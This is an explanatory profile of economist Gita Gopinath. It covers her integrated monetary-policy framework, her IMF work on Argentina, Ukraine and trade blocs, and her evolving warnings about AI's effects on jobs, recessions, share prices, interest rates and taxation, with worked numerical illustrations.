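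Take two hypothetical countries that both use pesos, at 10 to the dollar. In each, nervous foreign investors sell $10 billion of peso bonds and want dollars. Currency dealers have to provide the dollars and hold the bonds until other buyers come along. They will do this only for an extra return, which in a simplified version of the models behind the framework is

premium = Γ × (outflow − reserves sold)

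The premium is in percent, the amounts are in billions of dollars, and Γ measures how shallow the market is. Suppose interest rates don't change and everybody expects the exchange rate to be back at 10 in a year. The dollar must then rise today by the premium, so that dealers earn it when the peso recovers.

- The first country has many dealers with plenty of capital, so Γ is 0.1 and the dollar rises by 1 percent. Its firms borrow in pesos and barely notice. The central bank should let the currency move and set its interest rate for inflation and jobs at home. Selling $8 billion of reserves would reduce the rise to 0.2 percent, which is a poor use of them.
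- The second country has few dealers, so Γ is 1.5 and the dollar rises by 15 percent. A firm there owes $100 million and has assets worth 1,200 million pesos. Its debt grows from 1,000 million to 1,150 million pesos, and its net worth drops from 200 million to 50 million. Lenders pull back, the firm cuts investment, and more investors may decide to leave. Higher interest rates would support the peso but would also squeeze the firm's customers. If the central bank sells $8 billion of reserves instead, the dollar rises by only 3 percent and the firm keeps 170 million of its net worth.

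The second country would have been safer still if it had limited its firms' dollar debts in calmer years, through bank regulation or perhaps a tax on foreign borrowing.

Basu, Boz, Gopinath, Roch and Unsal worked out the theory in a 2020 IMF paper and then in *Integrated Monetary and Financial Policies for Small Open Economies*, which *Econometrica* published in 2025. Their model combines dollar pricing with shallow currency markets and limits on borrowing, and they solve for the best mix of the four tools. They find that the traditional advice, to set the interest rate for the home economy and let the currency float, can be enough even when markets are imperfect. A country needs the other tools when the shock hits a particular weakness, as the bond sale does in the second country.

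Critics fear that governments will use the framework to justify capital controls. The IMF spent decades encouraging countries to open up to foreign capital, and politicians may welcome an excuse to stop investors from taking their money out in response to bad policy. In March 2022 the IMF also changed its official position to accept some controls on inflows as a precaution. Before that, it had mostly accepted them only during surges of foreign money.

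The 2020 paper argues that having a tool is no reason to use it, because each one suits only certain problems. The IMF likewise advises against using intervention or controls to avoid a necessary change, such as a fall in an overvalued currency. This answers the charge that the theory favours controls in general, but the theory is still hard to apply. Officials can't observe Γ directly and must judge quickly whether investors are panicking or have good reason to leave. A government that has mismanaged its budget will say they are panicking. Firms may also borrow more in dollars if they expect the central bank to rescue the currency every time.

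### Argentina and Ukraine

As first deputy, Gopinath dealt with countries where such questions were urgent. Argentina was already the IMF's biggest debtor. It had obtained a record loan in 2018, before she joined, and drawn about $44 billion of it. On 25 March 2022 the Executive Board approved a new 30-month programme for about that amount, mainly so that Argentina could repay the old loan. The new programme failed to stabilize the economy, and consumer prices rose by 211 percent in 2023. On 11 April 2025, after Javier Milei had become president and cut spending sharply, the Board approved another $20 billion over four years, with $12 billion available at once.

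The Board approved a four-year programme of about $15.6 billion for Ukraine on 31 March 2023. The IMF normally lends only if it is reasonably sure that a country can repay, which is hard to establish during an invasion. Two weeks earlier, the IMF had changed its rules to allow full programmes for countries facing exceptionally high uncertainty. Ukraine's official creditors and donors also gave assurances about its debts and future financing.

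Gopinath's own part is harder to establish. According to her CV, she oversaw both programmes, and the IMF (2025) credited her with "a strong contribution" to them. She went to Buenos Aires in February 2024 to meet Milei and his economic team, and she gave the keynote address at the Ukrainian central bank's research conference that year. But IMF staff negotiate a programme's terms with the government, the managing director recommends it, and the Board decides, so she alone doesn't deserve the credit for these loans' successes or the blame for their failures. The public record doesn't link her to any particular condition.

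### Is trade splitting into blocs?

The invasion of Ukraine also led her to study whether countries were now trading less with political rivals. *Changing Global Linkages: A New Cold War?*, which she wrote with Gourinchas, Presbitero and Topalova, sorted countries into a bloc leaning towards the United States, a bloc leaning towards China, and a nonaligned group. The *Journal of International Economics* published it in January 2025.

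They compared the change in trade between the blocs with the change within them, because looking only at trade between the blocs before and after the invasion would mislead. A recession in Germany, say, reduces its trade with friends and rivals alike. They made the comparison with a gravity model, the standard way of explaining how much two countries trade by their size, the distance between them and similar factors. After the invasion, trade between the blocs fell by roughly 12 percent relative to trade within them, and foreign direct investment by about 20 percent. If trade within the blocs had grown by 5 percent, for example, a 12 percent relative decline would mean that trade between them fell by about 8 percent.

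The split was still small compared with the one in the early Cold War, when trade between the Western and Soviet blocs collapsed. Nonaligned countries also play a larger part today. As China's share of US imports fell, countries such as Mexico and Vietnam sold more to the United States while receiving more Chinese goods and investment. Gopinath and her co-authors called these countries "connectors" and thought they had probably made world trade more resilient.

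The 12 percent is good evidence that trade routes have changed since 2022, but it probably overstates how far the two blocs have stopped relying on each other, because their goods can still reach each other through the connectors. If a Chinese component reaches the United States inside a Vietnamese appliance, customs records show less direct trade between the rivals, but the American buyer still depends on the Chinese factory.

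### Return to Harvard

On 21 July 2025 the IMF announced that Gopinath would leave at the end of August to become the first Gregory and Ania Coffey Professor of Economics at Harvard. She said she wanted to return to research and train "the next generation of economists".

On 18 September Georgieva proposed Dan Katz as Gopinath's successor (IMF, 2025). Katz was chief of staff to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and had worked on the department's negotiations with China and its economic partnership with Ukraine. He trained as a lawyer and had also worked at Goldman Sachs and a hedge fund. He took office on 6 October with much the same duties as Gopinath, including surveillance of the world economy and oversight of large lending programmes (IMF, 2025).

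## How did AI enter her work, and what has she said about it?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after Gopinath became first deputy managing director. She had not researched AI, but the IMF economists whose work she oversaw were starting to ask how generative AI, which produces text and images, would affect growth and jobs. Her speeches and articles on AI drew heavily on their work.

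Gopinath gave an early lecture on AI, *The Power and Perils of the "Artificial Hand"*, at the University of Glasgow in June 2023 for the 300th anniversary of Adam Smith's birth. She cited a study in which customer-service agents with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7 percent over a decade. She was less confident about jobs. Earlier automation had mostly removed middle-skill work, but AI might also hold down pay in well-paid occupations and reduce the number of middle managers. She shared the economist Daron Acemoglu's concern that AI could replace people without creating better work for them.

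Gopinath also pointed out that one company dominated the market for AI chips, and that only a few corporations had the data and computing power that many models need. She supported rules that depend on how risky a system is, as in the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal.

The last part of the lecture was about trust. Smith thought people behave decently largely because they can imagine themselves in someone else's place. Gopinath worried that machines that use language as people do could weaken this bond between people, and that false information could distort the signals, including prices, that markets depend on.

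In *Harnessing AI for Global Good*, a December 2023 article for the IMF's magazine, she focused on international rules. The EU, the United States, Britain and China were regulating AI differently, and she feared that this would slow the spread of AI's benefits and feed rivalry between them. She wanted shared global principles, perhaps modeled on the Paris climate agreement, and an expert body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She also said that institutions such as the IMF could promote the free flow of processors and data. The United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, was then restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

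The article also cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing assignments by 40 percent. Gopinath acknowledged that results like this don't translate directly into national growth. If such writing took up a tenth of all working hours, for example, the saving would be 4 percent of hours, or about 0.4 percent a year if firms took a decade to adopt the technology.

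### Which jobs are exposed?

AI exposure is the degree to which a job's tasks overlap with what AI can do. AI may help workers in exposed jobs or replace them. In the December article, Gopinath reported IMF estimates that at least 60 percent of employment in the United States and Britain was in highly exposed occupations. The share was closer to 40 percent in Brazil and South Africa and below 30 percent in India, where many people work in agriculture. She warned that India could still lose work if companies in rich countries replaced its call centres with AI.

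In January 2024, IMF economists published worldwide estimates of how exposed jobs are to AI in *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. They also assessed which exposed workers AI was more likely to assist than replace, partly by considering how willing society would be to leave the work to a machine. Judges and telemarketers both have exposed jobs, but few people would accept a machine as a judge.

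Four months later, Gopinath gave figures for the jobs at risk of replacement:

| Country group | Jobs exposed to AI, January 2024 | Jobs at risk of replacement, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 30% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 20% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 18% |

Rich countries have the most jobs at risk, but poor countries have a larger share of their exposed jobs at risk, about 70 percent compared with half in the other two groups. The figures are not forecasts of layoffs, since an employer may find it too expensive or troublesome to replace someone even if AI can do the work. They could also be too low, because the exposure ratings behind them date from before ChatGPT and AI can now do much more.

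### The warning about the next recession

Gopinath presented these figures in *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), a speech at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. She focused on the risk that AI could turn an ordinary recession into a long and deep crisis, rather than on privacy, misinformation and security, which others had already warned about.

She began with AI's effect on jobs. In good times, profitable firms can afford to automate and still keep workers whose labour has become less valuable to them. In a recession, they cut costs by letting these workers go. For example, an insurer with 100 claims clerks might buy software that can do the work of 30 of them. It keeps all 100 while business is good, dismisses 30 when sales fall, and has no reason to rehire them when sales recover. If many firms do this at once, output recovers but employment doesn't, which economists call a jobless recovery. Many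 of the unemployed may lack the skills for the remaining jobs, and if they can't repay their debts, banks lose money too.

Financial markets could then make things worse. Investment firms increasingly use AI models to decide what to buy and sell, and Gopinath argued that such models do badly in situations unlike their training data. In an unfamiliar recession, many of them might sell risky assets at the same time. Prices would fall, which would make selling look right and prompt more of it. AI now handles unfamiliar problems much better than it did in 2024, which weakens this part of the argument. But if most funds rely on the same few models, they may still all sell together, even when each decision is sensible on its own.

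Supply chains were her third concern. Companies that let AI plan their production could all make similar forecasting errors when old patterns stop holding, and end up with too much stock of some goods and severe shortages of others.

Gopinath made three proposals:

- **Taxes.** Governments should stop favouring investments that replace workers.
- **Workers.** They should spend more on education and training, and make unemployment insurance broader and more generous.
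- **Finance and supply chains.** Regulators should learn more about AI and might require financial firms to disclose how they use it. Companies should test their models against unprecedented events.

The tax proposal rests on IMF research which found that several countries, including the United States and Germany, have lower effective tax rates on equipment and software that tend to replace workers than on equipment and software that tend to help them. Suppose a firm can earn 9 percent before tax on a program that replaces its clerks, or 10 percent on one that makes them more productive. If the first return is taxed at 10 percent and the second at 25 percent, the firm keeps 8.1 percent by replacing the clerks and 7.5 percent by helping them. It will replace them, even though the other program would have produced more. Gopinath wanted governments to reconsider the tax breaks that already favour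 AI, and said she was not calling for a special tax on it.

She ended by saying she was "outlining a significant risk, not making a prediction." She repeated the warning at a Fortune conference that November. *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption* (Confino, 2024) reports that she told policymakers not to take comfort from the lack of layoffs so far, because the effect might appear only when a recession came.

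### Do firms really automate in recessions?

Her main evidence was research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu. In Geneva she said that since the mid-1980s, nearly 90 percent of US job losses from automation had come in the first year of a recession. But Jaimovich and Siu measured employment in routine occupations, such as clerical and factory work. Automation is only one reason it fell. Factories also moved abroad, and construction collapsed after 2007. Their result also depends on only three recessions, in 1990, 2001 and 2008.

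The timing of job losses can also mislead us about the timing of automation. Suppose there are 100 jobs, and automation removes one routine job every year for ten years. Economic growth adds one job in each of the first nine years, and a recession destroys five in the tenth. Employment stays at 100 for nine years and then drops to 94, so the entire net loss comes in the recession even though automation was steady.

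Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn provide better evidence for Gopinath's mechanism. Their paper *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018) compared American cities that the 2008 recession hit to different degrees. Employers in the harder-hit cities raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements by more and kept them higher for years. Firms there also invested more in computers. Steady automation would not easily explain this, since it should have affected all cities at much the same pace.

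The pattern may be limited to the United States, however. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 rich countries between 1970 and 2011. Employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with many routine tasks or many robots. They concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. Their data cover only the beginning of the recovery from the 2008 crisis, but their findings are hard to reconcile with Gopinath's claim that the loss of routine jobs drove a jobless recovery in Western Europe as well.

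The latest American recession doesn't fit the pattern either. US employment regained its previous level less than two and a half years after the pandemic began, compared with more than six years after the 2008 crisis. Government support in 2020 was exceptionally large, so the episode doesn't refute her, but it shows that a deep recession doesn't have to lead to a jobless recovery. On this evidence, her warning is credible for the United States and fairly speculative elsewhere.

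By 2026 AI had not caused widespread job losses. Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In October the IMF's managing director wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that she saw "no apparent impact" on jobs so far (Georgieva, 2026).

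This is what Gopinath's argument implies for the years before a recession, but it would also be true if AI never caused mass layoffs, so the data can't yet show whether she is right. Georgieva also cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific that found demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI. If firms there are already hiring fewer people, some of the adjustment is happening without a recession, and they may have fewer surplus workers to dismiss in the next one.

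### Her work since returning to Harvard

Gopinath holds the Coffey chair in economics. She is also a professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the Belfer Center's *Gita Gopinath*, which lists seats on advisory bodies for the French president, the European Investment Bank and the Chicago Fed.

Her Harvard department profile, *Gita Gopinath*, lists her as founding director of the Global Economics Lab. The lab combines research with policy work on four subjects: AI; stablecoins (digital tokens that usually track the dollar) and dollar dominance; trade and finance; and the mix of economic and financial policies. The lab is new and has no publicly listed research on AI yet. Since leaving the IMF, she has given her views on AI in talks, articles and interviews.

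At the annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, she told Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum (2026) podcast, that AI would be an important source of growth because it could transform every field. She said estimates of its effect on productivity growth ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year. In November 2024 she had cited an IMF range with the same low end but a high end of 0.8 points.

In April, Gopinath told GZERO Media (2026) that the boost to the US economy from AI investment and the damage from tariffs had been "almost equivalent". She added that there was no clear evidence yet that AI was behind the country's strong productivity growth. At a Harvard panel in March, the moderator asked whether the US would be in recession without AI investment, and she said no.

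She worried that the growth might be jobless. She said in Davos that if AI displaced workers quickly, the middle class could shrink and people would not "stay quiet". She said young people seemed to be having a harder time finding work, though some were using AI to start businesses.

### What if AI shares crash?

Gopinath expects AI to succeed as a technology but doubts that AI companies will earn enough to justify their share prices, because they compete fiercely. In October 2025, she estimated in *The Economist* that a crash like the one after the dot-com boom would destroy about $35 trillion of wealth, including roughly $20 trillion held by American households.

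In *The Third Wave* (2026), a May speech at an Atlanta Fed conference, she calculated that such a crash would lower US GDP by 2.5 percentage points through lost wealth alone. A rough check gives a similar figure. If households lose $20 trillion and cut their spending by 3.5 cents for each dollar lost, spending falls by $700 billion, or a little over 2 percent of the US economy.

The rest of the world would suffer too. By her figures, foreigners hold US equities worth about 44 percent of the GDP of all other countries, up from about 20 percent before the 2008 crisis. But American households owe less relative to GDP than they did then, and banks are stronger, so she thought a crash more likely to resemble the dot-com bust than a banking crisis. She was less sure about hedge funds and other lightly regulated lenders, and about what would happen if investors stopped treating US government debt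 as safe.

She suggested two possible triggers. One was a surprise like the January 2025 release of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, after which AI shares fell sharply. The other was a rise in interest rates to fight inflation, as happened before the dot-com bust.

### How AI investment can raise interest rates

In May 2026 Gopinath appeared on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, in the episode *Gita Gopinath on Why Interest Rates Have Surged All Around the World*. Her explanations for the rise in rates included the AI boom's need for capital, demographics and high public debt.

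Companies that build data centres compete with everyone else for savings. Consider a closed economy in which people save 700 + 50*r* billion dollars a year, where *r* is the interest rate in percent. The government borrows 300 billion whatever the rate, and firms outside AI borrow 800 − 50*r*. If AI companies borrow *A* billion, the interest rate must settle where saving equals borrowing:

700 + 50*r* = 300 + (800 − 50*r*) + *A*

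Without AI borrowing, the interest rate is 4 percent and other firms borrow 600 billion. If AI companies borrow 100 billion, the rate rises to 5 percent and other firms borrow 550 billion. Half of the money for the data centres comes from extra saving and half from projects other firms give up. Economists call this crowding out. The government still borrows 300 billion but pays more interest on it, which matters when public debt is at a record high. In the real world, some of the savings come from abroad, so the pressure on interest rates spreads to other countries.

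AI investment can also add to inflation, because data centres need chips, electricity and skilled workers faster than the economy can supply them. The New York Fed (2026) reported that the major AI firms had committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and that higher input costs were now raising consumer electronics prices. If these increases spread to other goods, central banks may have to raise interest rates.

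The effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. At first, the largest technology companies could pay for much of their investment out of profits. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* shows that their investment has since outgrown their cash flow, so they now need the bond market. According to Georgieva, these companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (2026), De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Dallas Fed list issuing such long-term bonds as one way AI could push up long-term rates. None of this evidence separates the effect of AI from the effect of government borrowing, which is also very large.

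If the AI boom raises interest rates, the higher rates would make a crash in AI shares more likely, because much of the profit investors hope for is far in the future. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5 percent, but only $56 at 6 percent.

### What has changed since 2023?

In 2023, Gopinath gave much of her attention to global AI regulation and to how persuasive machines might affect society. By 2026, she was talking mostly about AI's effects on share prices, interest rates, jobs and taxes.

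Her position on tax has also developed. At the Harvard panel, transcribed in DeSmith's *From the Studio*, she said that governments would need a higher tax on capital income if AI greatly reduced workers' share of income. Most tax revenue comes from labour, so existing social programmes would otherwise become unaffordable. She preferred a capital income tax to a wealth tax because it brings in money more predictably, but didn't expect countries to raise it without "huge amounts of social turmoil". This goes well beyond removing tax breaks, but is compatible with her 2024 refusal to call for a special AI tax, since a tax on capital income would apply to all companies and investors.

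She has said little about the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. In both 2023 texts she cited that year's statement by more than 350 AI industry leaders, which called for making the risk of "extinction" from AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In the December article she found it "telling" that even pioneers of the technology were wary. She didn't discuss how such a disaster might happen or how to prevent it, and she has not made it a theme of her work since. She came closest to the subject in Geneva, when she advised companies to keep enough human oversight of their AI models to prevent "cascading breakdowns", but she was talking about financial markets and supply chains.
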